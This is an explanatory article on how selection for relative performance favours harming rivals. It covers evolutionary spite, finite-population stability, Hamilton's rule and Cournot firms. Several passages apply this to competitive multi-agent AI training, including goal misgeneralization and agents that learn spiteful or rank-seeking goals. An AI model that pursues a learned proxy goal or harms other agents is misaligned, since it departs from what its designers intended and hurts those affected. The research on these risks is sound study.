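# Selection for relative performance in evolution and in competitive multi-agent AI training

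## What it means to succeed relative to others

A process selects for relative performance when it chooses which individuals, strategies or computer programs to keep by comparing them with one another instead of with a fixed standard. Natural selection works this way when places in the next generation are limited. So do several methods of training artificial intelligence (AI), in which programs play against copies of themselves, or developers train many programs side by side and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. An individual can then get ahead by doing better or by making its competitors do worse. Biologists have modelled harm to competitors since at least 1970, when W. D. Hamilton published an account of selfish and spiteful behaviour. Some AI researchers now ask whether competitive training could produce agents that harm others or care about outranking them.

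Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. If it does, its own score falls to 9, but it leads by 2 because the other's falls to 7. A process that copies the higher scorer of each pair will copy the agent that gave up the point, while a process that copies every agent with at least 10 points will copy neither. Under the pairwise rule, this behavior will spread. Everyone's score will then fall, because two agents that both do it lose 4 points each and finish with 6.

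Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, gave 346 people a similar choice. Participants earned points, then could spend up to 10 of them to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by 3 points for each point spent. The partner was actually a computer program and could not respond. About 66% of participants raised the partner's score, 25% left it alone and 8% lowered it. The 8% may be too high, because of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a check question, only 9 correctly reported what they had done. However, the experiment did not select participants by score. Points turned into a cash bonus, and finishing ahead of the partner earned nothing extra.

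### Payoff, fitness and the comparison group

A payoff is whatever an agent gains or loses in an interaction, such as points, money, food or a training score. Its absolute payoff is that amount, regardless of what others gain. Its relative payoff is that amount minus the average payoff of the other agents in its comparison group. The comparison group is the set of agents against which a process measures an agent's success when it determines who reproduces, stays or gets copied. The same act can raise relative payoff in one group and lower it in another. If an agent has a single rival, giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's points raises its relative payoff by 2. If the group also contains nine unaffected bystanders, the same act lowers the others' average by only 0.3, so the agent's relative payoff falls by 0.7.

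In that larger group, its relative payoff falls from 0 to −0.7. A process that copies the top scorer would copy a bystander instead, since the bystanders still have 10 points.

Selection is any process in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they perform. In biology, the measure of performance is fitness. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) defines fitness as the number of an individual's offspring that survive to adulthood, rather than the number it produces. An animal that spends energy seizing a larger territory may produce fewer young but have more of them survive to adulthood, because they face less competition for space.

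In a population of constant size, Patel and colleagues assume, the fitness effects of a harmful act sum to zero:

−C + B₁ + B₂ = 0

Here −C is the effect on the actor, B₁ the effect on those it harms and B₂ the effect on everyone else. Places in the next generation cannot vanish, so others take whatever places the victim loses, whereas 4 points vanished when one agent spent points to harm the other. The same accounting applies to a small group that competes for its own set of places, such as male fig wasps fighting over the females inside one fig. *Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality*, which combines a model with an experimental game, uses the term "scale of competition" for the extent to which individuals compete with their interaction partners or with the entire population.

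### Games and reinforcement learning

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. If one agent gives up 1 point to make another lose 3, the game is general-sum because both lose points. Scored by relative payoff, the same move gives the first agent +2 and the second −2. Relative payoffs add up to zero in any game, with any number of players, as long as each player is compared with all the others. A developer who rewards relative payoff therefore turns every task into a zero-sum game, including tasks in which cooperation would have left all the agents with more.

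Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and this policy is usually a neural network. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numerical settings that determine its behaviour) to increase the total reward the agent can expect. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), the agent received +1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for every other step.

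A designer uses the reward to express what they want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)*, a paper on what rewards can represent, distinguishes the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which learns. In competitive training, the designer may reward the agent for beating an opponent, but what the agent has learned to pursue remains an open question.

### Selected behaviour, trained objective and held goal

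Three claims about competitive training are easy to confuse: that a process selects behaviour that beats others, that a training objective rewards beating others, and that an agent wants to beat others for its own sake.

Selection can favour behaviour that beats others even when winning isn't rewarded. Suppose a team trains ten programs in a shared environment, rewards each one only for its own score, and keeps the best. If the programs can interfere with each other, doing so can improve a program's chance of being kept. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue formally in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that when only the agent with the highest fitness survives, an agent raises its chance of surviving by reducing the fitness of the others. A training objective rewards beating others only if the reward or score itself depends on how the others do, as with a score of +1 for a win and −1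 for a defeat.

Neither fact establishes what the agent wants. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, an agent may lower a rival's score because only the higher scorer advances to the next round. If it would leave the rival alone when both could advance, lowering the rival's score was an instrumental goal. An agent with the terminal goal of ranking above others would still have a reason to lower the rival's score.

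Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", if it optimizes for anything. For example, people designed the bottle cap to hold water in, but it pursues no goal. They also compare training with evolution, which selects organisms for genetic fitness but has produced humans who mostly do not care how common their genes are and may decide to have no children. They say they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it mainly as an illustration and a proof that what a system is optimized to do can differ from what it optimizes for.

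Their maze example shows how the gap could arise in training. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things then earn the same reward, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects will separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* defines the resulting failure, goal misgeneralization, as behaviour in deployment that follows a proxy goal which had encouraged similar behaviour to the intended goal during training. Competitive training can create the same ambiguity. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player succeeds exactly to the extent that the other fails, so training on that game alone cannot favour agents that care about their own success over agents that care about the opponent's failure, or the reverse.

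Brown and Young tested how goals carry over in 108 maze agents, most of which they trained on one goal object and then on another. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly coherent. A model that gave each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. After training on the second goal, agents also still favoured features of the first to some extent, even when the second goal did not share them. An early phase of competitive training might have a similar lasting effect, but these were small networks in mazes without rivals. Brown and Young also inferred preferences from choices, so they measured what Hubinger and colleagues would call a behavioural objective, as distinct from the objective a system represents internally and uses to choose its actions.

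In people, too, a desire to outdo others can be hard to distinguish from a desire to do well. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, compared two questionnaires that sort people by how they weigh their own outcomes against another person's, using data from 8,021 participants. One questionnaire offers choices such as 480 points for each person, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Choosing the last option means giving up 60 points to widen a lead from 260 to 400, and the researchers classify people as competitors if they choose this way in at least six of nine items. In some items on the other questionnaire, the same option serves both personal gain and relative gain, and there competitors tended to make the same choices as people who cared only about their own outcome.

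### Harming, spite and rank-seeking

Harming means any act that lowers another's payoff or fitness, whatever its effect on the actor. Evolutionary spite is narrower: it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient. If an animal harms a neighbour at an immediate loss to itself, and the reduced competition then lets more of its own offspring survive, Patel and colleagues classify the act as selfish harming, because they count the total effect on the actor, including this feedback. D. B. Krupp, whose proposal they reject, would classify by the immediate effects alone and call the same act spiteful. Popular accounts often use "spite" even more loosely. An essay in Undark (2018) applies it to any case in which organisms accept an absolute loss for a relative advantage, which would cover the agent that gave up 1 to remove 3.

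Psychological spite is defined by motive. Watson and colleagues call harm spiteful when it is an end in itself, whereas punishment uses harm to change what the target does later. A spiteful preference, in this sense, is a terminal preference for another's loss. Macé and colleagues include preferences that apply only under some conditions, such as a person's desire to hurt those who wronged them, even when doing so deters nobody. Behavior can fit either the fitness definition or the motive definition without fitting the other. A bacterium can meet the fitness definition without wanting anything, and a vindictive person who meets the motive definition may leave more descendants than a gentle one.

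Rank-seeking is also a motive, but a different one, in which the agent values ranking above others for its own sake. Suppose the agent that leads by 9 points to 7 can give up another point to remove 3 more from its rival. The scores would become 8 and 4, but the order would not change, so an agent that cares only about rank would keep its point. An agent with a spiteful preference might give up the point, but so might one that values the size of its lead. Giving up the point therefore rules out pure rank-seeking but does not prove spite.

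Experimenters often meet this ambiguity. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work in which chimpanzees took away a partner's food mostly after a theft, while capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more, however it got the food. They interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. A concern with relative standing would explain the capuchins' behaviour equally well, since they reacted to the partner having more. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that human punishment also often serves to equalise or raise the punisher's payoff or status relative to the target's.

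Economists have tried to pull the motives apart in "joy-of-destruction" games, in which players can destroy each other's money without any material gain. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments, write the utility of player i, who either destroys (dᵢ = 1) or does not (dᵢ = 0), as a sum of separate motives:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + s(πᵢ, πⱼ) + αᵢdᵢ + βᵢ(δᵢdᵢ) + rᵢ(dⱼ)dᵢ

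πᵢ is the player's own material payoff, and s is the value the player places on how it compares with the other player's. The α term represents satisfaction from the act of destroying, the β term satisfaction that grows with the damage δᵢ, and the r term a response to harm the other player has done or seems likely to do. Only the β term strictly fits a spiteful preference, because the satisfaction in α comes from the act itself, however little damage it does. Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell when one team of experimenters gave participants something else to do, so boredom may explain some of the destruction.

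Fear explains a good deal more. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Other experiments with one-sided power found rates of 11% and 15.5%, so a minority may harm others even when they have nothing to fear or gain. The size of that minority is hard to estimate. Across the literature, people destroy about 30% of the time when they can, but Watson and colleagues object that most of these games offer a choice between harming and doing nothing. They found far less spite when participants could also be generous.

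Whether an agent succeeds by giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 depends on how the selection process uses the scores. It matters which others the agent is compared with, how many of them there are, and whether the agent can affect how they perform. It also matters what passes to the next round, which could be a gene, a habit that others imitate, or a network's weights, along with any goal those weights may encode.

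## Why small populations reward harming rivals

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test of whether selection will preserve a way of behaving. A strategy, meaning a rule for how to act in some interaction, is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if a few mutants who act differently cannot spread once everyone else follows it. Let w(A|X) be the payoff to an individual that plays A against one that plays X. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, gives the test as two conditions that X must meet against every alternative A:

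w(A|X) ≤ w(X|X)

if w(A|X) = w(X|X), then w(X|A) > w(A|A)

Mutants are rare, so nearly all of each player's payoff comes from meeting X players, and the first condition compares how A and X do against them. Meetings with mutants matter only if A and X do equally well against X players.

This test assumes an infinite population, where a mutant gains no advantage by lowering its own payoff to harm others. Even if it harms everyone it meets, it meets only a negligible fraction of its competitors, so their average payoff stays the same while its own falls.

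The economist M. E. Schaffer worked out in 1988 and 1989 what changes when the population has a limited size, N. The change comes from the fact that no individual plays against itself. If one mutant A lives among N − 1 residents who play X, the mutant meets only residents, while each resident meets N − 2 other residents and the mutant. Their average payoffs are:

mutant: w(A|X)

resident: [(N − 2) × w(X|X) + w(X|A)] / (N − 1)

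If the mutant A is harmful, a resident's payoff against it, w(X|A), is low. This lowers the residents' average payoff but does not affect the mutant's, because the mutant never faces itself.

X is a finite-population ESS if no single mutant can earn more than the residents. When everyone plays X, everyone's relative payoff is 0, so this condition means that nobody can raise their relative payoff by switching. X therefore maximises relative payoff when the others play X, but it need not maximise absolute payoff.

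Schaffer applied the idea to the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. According to Neill, Schaffer found that the stable strategy is to play hawk more often in a finite population than in an infinite one, and more often still as the population shrinks.

In the smallest possible population, two players face only each other, and an action is stable if a player using it never scores less than the opponent. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give a simple example with two actions, A and B. Two A players earn 4 each, and two B players earn nothing. When A meets B, A earns 1 and B earns 2. Each player earns more by choosing A, whatever the other does. However, only B is stable, because a player who switches from A to B against an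 A player gives up 2 points but lowers the other's score by 3, and so finishes ahead.

Some games have no such strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, every action loses to another one, so a mutant can always outscore the residents. Duersch and colleagues prove that a finite symmetric two-player game lacks a stable action only when, as in rock-paper-scissors, every action earns less than some other action played against it.

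### How population size dilutes harm

Suppose everyone starts with the same payoff, and a single mutant pays c to inflict damage D on one other individual, chosen at random. The mutant's payoff falls by c. The other N − 1 individuals lose D between them, so their average falls by D/(N − 1). The mutant's advantage over that average is:

D/(N − 1) − c

If a mutant loses c = 1 by harming a rival, and the rival loses D = 10, then in a population of 5 the others lose 2.5 on average and the mutant comes out 1.5 ahead. In a population of 11, the others lose 1 on average, the same as the mutant. In a population of 50, they lose about 0.2, and the mutant falls behind by about 0.8. In *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, Smead and Forber (2019) express the same rule as a limit on population size, with harming favored only if N is below D/c + 1, which is 11 in this example. Hamilton reached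 a similar conclusion by treating an individual in a small population as less genetically related than average to everyone else.

The limit stays the same as harming spreads. A harmer doesn't attack itself, so it has one fewer potential attacker than a non-harmer. On average, it therefore loses D/(N − 1) less to attacks, however many harmers there are. In the population of 5, harming keeps its advantage of 1.5 points until everyone does it. Each individual then loses an average of 11 points a round, 1 for its own attack and 10 from the attacks of others.

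Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, analyses a 2014 model by Patrick Forber and Rory Smead in which the harm consists of withholding help. An individual receives b if its partner helps and 1 if its partner doesn't, and refusing to help costs the refuser a. Selection favours refusal when:

b > a(N − 1) + 1

The dilution rule applies here too, with damage b − 1 and cost a. With 100 individuals and a cost of 0.1, selection favors refusal once help is worth more than 10.9. The paradox in Heydon's title is that more valuable help makes refusal more likely to evolve, because a refuser then deprives its partner of more. Heydon finds that an extra cost whenever two refusers meet makes it harder for refusal to spread. This cost doesn't affect the first refuser, which has no other refuser to meet.

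Population size matters in these cases because the mutant harms one individual at a time. If it instead gives up c to lower every other individual's payoff by D, their average falls by D and its advantage is D − c. With the same numbers, that advantage is 9 points whether the population is 5 or 5 million. The harm must spare the mutant, however. If the mutant also lost D, the damage would cancel out and it would be c behind the others.

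The limit also does not apply to harm that does not lower the harmer's own payoff, since D/(N − 1) is positive for any N. Neill gives an example in which residents earn 2 from one another and a mutant also earns 2 from a resident, but a resident who meets a mutant earns 0. The residents pass Maynard Smith's test because two mutants who meet lose 1 each. A lone mutant still outscores the residents in a population of any finite size, though by less as the population grows. The mutants stop spreading once there are three of them. A few harmers can therefore persist in a finite population even when the infinite-population model predicts that they would die out.

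Most of these papers call the behaviour spite. Patel and colleagues class it as selfish harming because they count the benefit that returns to the actor. They find that true spite requires an actor to direct its harm at individuals less related to it than others are. The two sides disagree about what to call the behaviour, but both accept that selection can favour it.

### Firms that compete for relative profit

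Economists study the same problem in markets. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose the price minus the cost of making one unit (the margin) equals 90 minus total output. A firm that makes x units while its rival makes y earns:

x(90 − x − y)

At a Nash equilibrium, neither firm can raise its own profit by changing only its own output. Here, each firm makes 30 units at a margin of 90 − 60 = 30 per unit, so each earns 900.

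If one firm now raises its output to 45, total output rises to 75 and the margin falls to 15. That firm earns 45 × 15 = 675, while its rival earns 30 × 15 = 450. The expansion reduces the firm's own profit by 225 and its rival's by 450, so a process that favors the more profitable firm will favor the one that expanded. For example, investors might close the less profitable firm, or its managers might copy the more profitable one.

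The firm's relative payoff is its profit minus its rival's:

x(90 − x − y) − y(90 − x − y) = (90x − x²) − (90y − y²)

The terms that contain both x and y cancel. The first bracket depends only on the firm's own output and peaks at 45, so an output of 45 maximizes relative profit whatever the rival does. Duersch and colleagues prove that this holds for every game whose relative payoffs separate in this way.

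When both firms produce 45, the margin is zero and neither earns anything. Either could earn 450 by cutting back to 30, but the other would then earn 675, and the firm that cut back would disappear. Customers benefit when both produce 45, because they can buy at cost.

Adding competitors does not solve the firms' problem, because a lower price hurts every seller at once. With nine firms, each makes 9 units at the Nash equilibrium and earns 81. If one raises its output to 10, the margin falls from 9 to 8. That firm then earns 80 and the other eight earn 72 each, so it loses 1 while each competitor loses 9. The stable output is 10 units each, which again brings profit to zero. If one firm then changes its output by d in either direction, it earns d² less than each of the others.

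Selection for relative payoff can also undermine joint work. In one game that Duersch and colleagues cover, the reward to two partners depends on the smaller of their two efforts. Suppose each partner gains 1 point per unit of that smaller effort and loses half a point per unit of its own. If both make an effort of 10, both earn 5. If one drops to 9, it earns 4.5 and its partner earns 4, so it comes out ahead even though both earn less than before. Both partners always receive the same benefit, so the one that makes less effort always scores higher. The stable effort is therefore zero, even though both would be better off working.

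### Pairwise comparison in a large population

Harming one individual at a time can also spread in a very large population if selection compares the two individuals who interacted. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, show this by changing the standard equation for how strategies spread. In the standard replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when its average payoff exceeds the population's average:

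dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. One harmer in an infinite population cannot change π̄, so harming that lowers the harmer's own payoff dies out.

In Morgan and Steiglitz's version, individuals meet in random pairs, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. The larger the gap between them, the more likely the switch. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff to i against j, the equation becomes:

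dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)

A harmer that loses 1 to make its victim lose 10 now beats that victim by 9. The rest of the population doesn't affect that contest, so N is effectively 2.

Their main example is the hawk–dove game. When two hawks meet, each gets −0.5. Two doves get 0.5 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0. Under the standard equation, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, and everyone averages 0.25. Under the pairwise equation, hawks beat doves every time they meet and eventually replace them all, which leaves everyone with −0.5. When hawks make up 90% of the population, doves average 0.05 and hawks average −0.35, but doves continue to disappear because they still lose every contest with a hawk.

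Morgan and Steiglitz also consider processes between the two equations. They replace aᵢⱼ with aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ, where α runs from 0 (the standard equation) to 1 (pure pairwise comparison). In simulations of 1,000 individuals with milder payoffs, the population settled at 667 hawks when α was 0 and at 815 when it was 0.1. At 0.2, all 1,000 became hawks, so even a modest amount of pairwise comparison can eliminate doves. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, because an animal's reproduction seldom depends on one contest, but they offer no field data on its size.

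Groups larger than two fit the same pattern. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes a 2011 model by C. Hilbe in which an infinite population forms random groups of N, and individuals both interact and reproduce within their group. Rescaling the payoffs in this model gives an equation that subtracts 1/(N − 1) of the other player's payoff from one's own. In groups of two, this is the difference between the two payoffs. In groups of five, giving up 1 unit of payoff to reduce another player's by 10 yields an advantage of 10/4 − 1 = 1.5, as in an isolated population of five. The N in the dilution rule is therefore the size of the comparison group, which may be much smaller than the whole population.

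### Chance, extinction and discriminating harm

These equations track which strategy does better on average, but in a population of 10 or 20, luck also affects who reproduces. Biologists call the resulting random changes drift. Its influence depends partly on the strength of selection, which is how much an individual's payoff affects its chances of reproducing.

In 2013, Smead and Forber showed that harming could evolve in finite populations that changed in size, and that it could help sustain itself by limiting population growth. Their 2019 simulations added chance, which the earlier model had left out. Each individual's chance of reproducing was a baseline of 0.1 plus its average payoff. Its risk of death rose with the number of individuals relative to the carrying capacity, the number the environment can support. Harming lowered the victim's payoff by 0.7 and the actor's by between 0.01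 and 0.05. Each population started with at most ten individuals of each type and ran for 10,000 generations.

Harming took over most often at a carrying capacity of 200. At 100 or below, populations of harmers tended to die out, while at 400 the harmless type usually won. The dilution rule helps explain the result at 200. At a cost of 0.01, selection favors harming in populations smaller than 71. With a carrying capacity of 200, births and deaths balance at about 162 individuals if none are harmers, and at about 20 if all are. Harming can therefore spread while the population is small and then keep its size below 71.

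Hamilton had dismissed this possibility, arguing that a population small enough to favour harming would already be in danger, and that harming would be like "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". The simulations support him at the lowest carrying capacities, but they show that harmers can persist for thousands of generations when harming only slightly reduces their own fitness and the environment supports a somewhat larger population.

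Harming spread much more easily when individuals could direct it at those unlike themselves. Smead and Forber added a strategy that harms only individuals using a different strategy, so its users avoid both the cost and the damage of harming one another. When this strategy was present from the start, it took over in at least 89% of runs across the same range of costs. It also took over in about 80% of runs with a cost of 0.1, damage of 0.3 and a carrying capacity of 400, although at that cost and damage indiscriminate harm is advantageous only in populations smaller than 4.

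Two assumptions help the strategy do so well. When it had to arise by mutation, it had come to dominate only 2.4% of populations after 10,000 generations, but 61.7% after a million. In the basic version, the strategy also recognises its own kind perfectly. Smead and Forber relaxed this assumption by letting individuals send one of two signals and respond to the signal they received. Nothing tied a signal to the sender's behaviour. With a cost of 0.1, strategies that harmed only senders of the other signal still made up about 42% of the population on average. Strategies that harmed everyone made up 0.2%, but their share rose to about 35% when the cost fell to 0.01.

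Drift can also spread harmful behaviour that selection opposes. According to Heydon, when Forber and Smead removed the advantage an individual gets from never meeting itself, selection could never favour refusing to help. Refusal still took over in some simulated populations, and its chances of doing so approached 50% as help became more valuable, because the payoff lost by refusing became tiny compared with everyone's total payoff. A simulation in which harming wins is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it, unless the modellers also check how often it would have won by chance.

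Several newer models use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Modellers often call players spiteful if they offer little but demand a lot, because they make deals fail, which hurts both players. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, found that such players can succeed when they disproportionately harm those with other strategies.

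*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) adds prejudice to this game. Prejudiced players offer more to one another and demand less, but treat unprejudiced players worse. The outcome depends on the strength of the prejudice. Suppose two spiteful players would normally offer 0.1 and demand 0.5. If both are prejudiced and move by 0.2 in each other's favour, the offer rises to 0.3 and the demand falls to 0.3. With prejudice at least this strong, they can make deals with each other while still refusing low offers from outsiders.

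Above this threshold, the share of spiteful players increased with both population size and selection strength, reaching about half in populations of 100 under strong selection. Below the threshold, it decreased as either increased. Under weak selection, the share stayed close to 25%, the level expected from drift alone, because two of the model's eight strategies are spiteful. Patra and colleagues attribute the lower level of spite in small populations to drift and mutation, since each new mutant makes up a larger fraction of a small population and competes with the dominant strategy.

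This result is compatible with the dilution rule because the two concern different mechanisms. Patra and colleagues' formula for short-term evolution averages a player's payoff over the entire population, including the player itself, so it leaves out the advantage that Schaffer identified. Their long-term formula excludes the player, yet under moderate selection spite still became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100. Spite succeeds in their model because prejudiced players cooperate with one another, and in a larger population chance interferes less with selection for that benefit.

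In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) studied repeated bargaining over a resource that shrinks when the players agree to use it and can recover when they don't. If the resource grew back slowly, low offers and high demands became common whenever it ran short. The failed deals let it recover, then fair splits became common and depleted it again. If it grew back quickly, fairness prevailed throughout. The researchers varied the size of each population from 10 to 100 but kept selection strength fixed. In the smallest populations, drift hid most of the effect of payoffs. In larger ones, spite became more common as the chance of another round increased, then declined slightly when another round was almost certain.

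In this model, players who make offers compete for reproduction only with each other, and so do players who respond. Wrecking a deal therefore harms someone the player does not compete with, so small numbers do not explain the spite here either. Its advantage comes from the larger resource that both sides can share later.

The strongest exception to the small-population rule is harm that outlasts the individual that causes it. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) models organisms that live in local populations and mostly stay near where they were born. They can damage the environment later generations inherit, which harms them too and doesn't target particular victims. This behaviour evolved even in local populations of 50, where losing 1 to make a single random neighbour lose 10 would leave an individual about 0.8 below the average.

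## Local competition and spite in living organisms

In a population of five, an individual raises its relative fitness if it gives up 1 unit of fitness to reduce a rival's by 10, because it has so few competitors. Hamilton reached this result by tracking copies of genes instead of comparing individuals. His method also covers harm that lowers the actor's own lifetime fitness, as when a bacterium bursts to release a toxin. A gene for such behaviour can spread only if other carriers of the gene benefit from it.

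### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a social behaviour when:

RB > C

C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains, and R is the relatedness between them. For full siblings R is usually 1/2, so selection favours giving up 1 unit of fitness to help a sibling if the sibling gains more than 2. A spiteful act has a positive C and a negative B, so it can satisfy the rule only if R is also negative.

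Negative relatedness makes no sense if R is the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. According to Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, Hamilton understood R as a regression coefficient, and discussions with George Price led him to accept that it could plausibly fall below zero. On this view R is positive if the recipient is more likely than the average member of the population to carry the actor's genes, and negative if it is less likely. Patel and colleagues write it as:

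R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the actor and recipient carry identical genes, and Q̄ is the average of that probability over the whole population, including the actor.

Suppose one of five individuals carries a new mutant gene. Its similarity to itself is 1 and its similarity to each of the others is 0, so its average similarity to the group is 0.2. Its relatedness (R) to any of the others is then (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −0.25. If it gives up 1 unit of fitness to reduce another individual's fitness by 10, the benefit (B) is −10 and RB is −0.25 × −10 = 2.5, which exceeds the 1 it gives up. In a population of N, the same calculation gives R = −1/(N − 1), which turns Hamilton's rule into the dilution rule. In a population of 50, R is only about −0.02.

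An actor that can recognise its relatives and spare them gains more from harming the rest. If one of the other four is the mutant's identical twin, the average similarity rises to 0.4, and relatedness to the three strangers falls to −0.4/0.6, or about −0.67. Selection would then favour losing up to 6.7 to take 10 from a stranger, compared with 2.5 without a twin.

### How local competition turns selection against helping

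Because −1/(N − 1) approaches zero so quickly as N grows, Hamilton expected spite only in tiny populations. Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) that the relevant population is the group within which individuals compete, however large the species is. The size of this competing group is also the N in the dilution rule.

Hamilton suggested that animals that stay near their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbours, since many neighbours would be kin. But kin who live side by side also compete. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed that in standard models this competition exactly cancels the effect of relatedness on selection for altruism, whatever the rate of dispersal.

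For example, a population might contain equal numbers of two kinds of group. In one kind, every member gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide a neighbour with 3, so everyone rises from 10 to 12. In the other, nobody helps and everyone stays at 10. If all the offspring compete across the whole population, the helpers' offspring take 12 of every 22 places, or about 55%. If each group fills a fixed number of places from its own offspring, the helpers' share stays at 50%, so their extra productivity gives them no advantage. In a group that contains both types, helpers have fewer offspring than neighbours who accept help and give none.

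Local competition can favor harming unrelated neighbors. Suppose a group consists of five cells from one clone and five strangers. One of the clone's cells bursts and releases a toxin that kills three strangers but spares its clonemates. Four clonemates and two strangers remain, so the clone's share of the group has risen from a half to two thirds. If the survivors fill the group's places in the next generation, the dead cell's genes become more common. If the survivors instead compete with a million cells from elsewhere, most of the places the victims would have taken go to cells without the toxin gene, and the clone has lost a cell for almost no benefit.

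In Gardner and West's argument, whether spite evolves depends on who benefits from the reduced competition when an actor harms strangers in its group. Under local competition, the benefit goes to the rest of the group, a large part of which is the actor's relatives. Under global competition, the benefit spreads across the whole population, and an average member of the population is no more likely to carry a rare gene than the strangers who were harmed.

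### Selfish harm or true spite

In 1982 Robert Boyd objected that under local competition the harmer must also get some of the relief from competition, so much apparent spite is really selfishness. Gardner answered that negative relatedness (R) already includes this relief, so it should not be counted again as a personal benefit. In 2020 West returned to the question with Matishalin Patel and Jay Biernaskie, and they reached a conclusion close to Boyd's for harm that falls on others at random.

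The disagreement is about how to count gains and losses. Suppose the same population of five has a fixed number of places in the next generation. The actor gives up 1 place to make a random victim lose 10, and all five individuals share the 11 freed places equally.

| | Immediate effect | Share of freed places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | −1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Victim | −10 | +2.2 | −7.8 |
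| Other three together | 0 | +6.6 | +6.6 |

Hamilton's tradition counts the immediate effects and puts the actor among those who benefit from reduced competition. Selection then favours the harm if:

−c − b₁/(N − 1) > 0

If the immediate cost c is 1 and the immediate effect on the victim b₁ is −10, the left side is −1 + 2.5 = 1.5. The −1 looks like a sacrifice and the 2.5 like a benefit through negative relatedness, so the act appears spiteful.

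Patel and colleagues instead treat the actor, the victims and the other beneficiaries as separate categories, and enter the total effect on each. Their condition is:

−C + R₁B₁ > 0, where R₁ = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)

Q₁ is the actor's genetic similarity to the victims, and Q₂ is its genetic similarity to the unharmed beneficiaries. If the actor harms others at random, victims and beneficiaries are equally similar to it, so R₁ is zero. Only −C, the total effect on the actor, remains. It is +1.2 here, so the actor gains from the harm and the act is selfish.

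Both calculations predict that the harm will spread. One gives 1.2, the actor's own gain, and the other gives 1.5, its lead over the average of the others, who lose 0.3 each. For indiscriminate harm, the first result is always (N − 1)/N times the second, so the two have the same sign.

An act is truly spiteful only if the actor still loses after receiving its share of the freed places. Suppose the actor immediately loses 3 instead of 1. The freed places now total 13, each individual's share is 2.6, and the actor has a net loss of 0.4. If one of the other four is the actor's twin and the victim is a stranger, the twin gains 2.6, so the gene they share gains 2.2. If the actor strikes at random, it hits its twin a quarter of the time, so the twin's average gain drops to 0.1 and the gene loses 0.3. Selection therefore favours the act only if the actor can direct it at non-relatives, which is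 why Patel and colleagues hold that spite needs kin discrimination, the ability to treat others differently according to how closely related they are.

They apply their accounting to an older model of territory size by Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker, who had suggested that animals might hold "super-territories", larger than they need, to keep others out. In the version that Patel and colleagues analyse, N individuals live in several local groups. A parent that takes more land has fewer young, with a cost of a for each extra unit of land. It also deprives its neighbours, who have fewer young as well, and this leaves fewer competitors for land in the next generation. The territory size at which selection stops pushing in either direction is:

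z* = 1/(aN)

If a is 0.05, the optimum is 1 unit of land in a population of 20 and 2 units in a population of 10. This optimum does not depend on how many of the young disperse. When fewer disperse, a parent's own young benefit more from the damage to its neighbours, but those neighbours are also closer relatives, and the two effects cancel.

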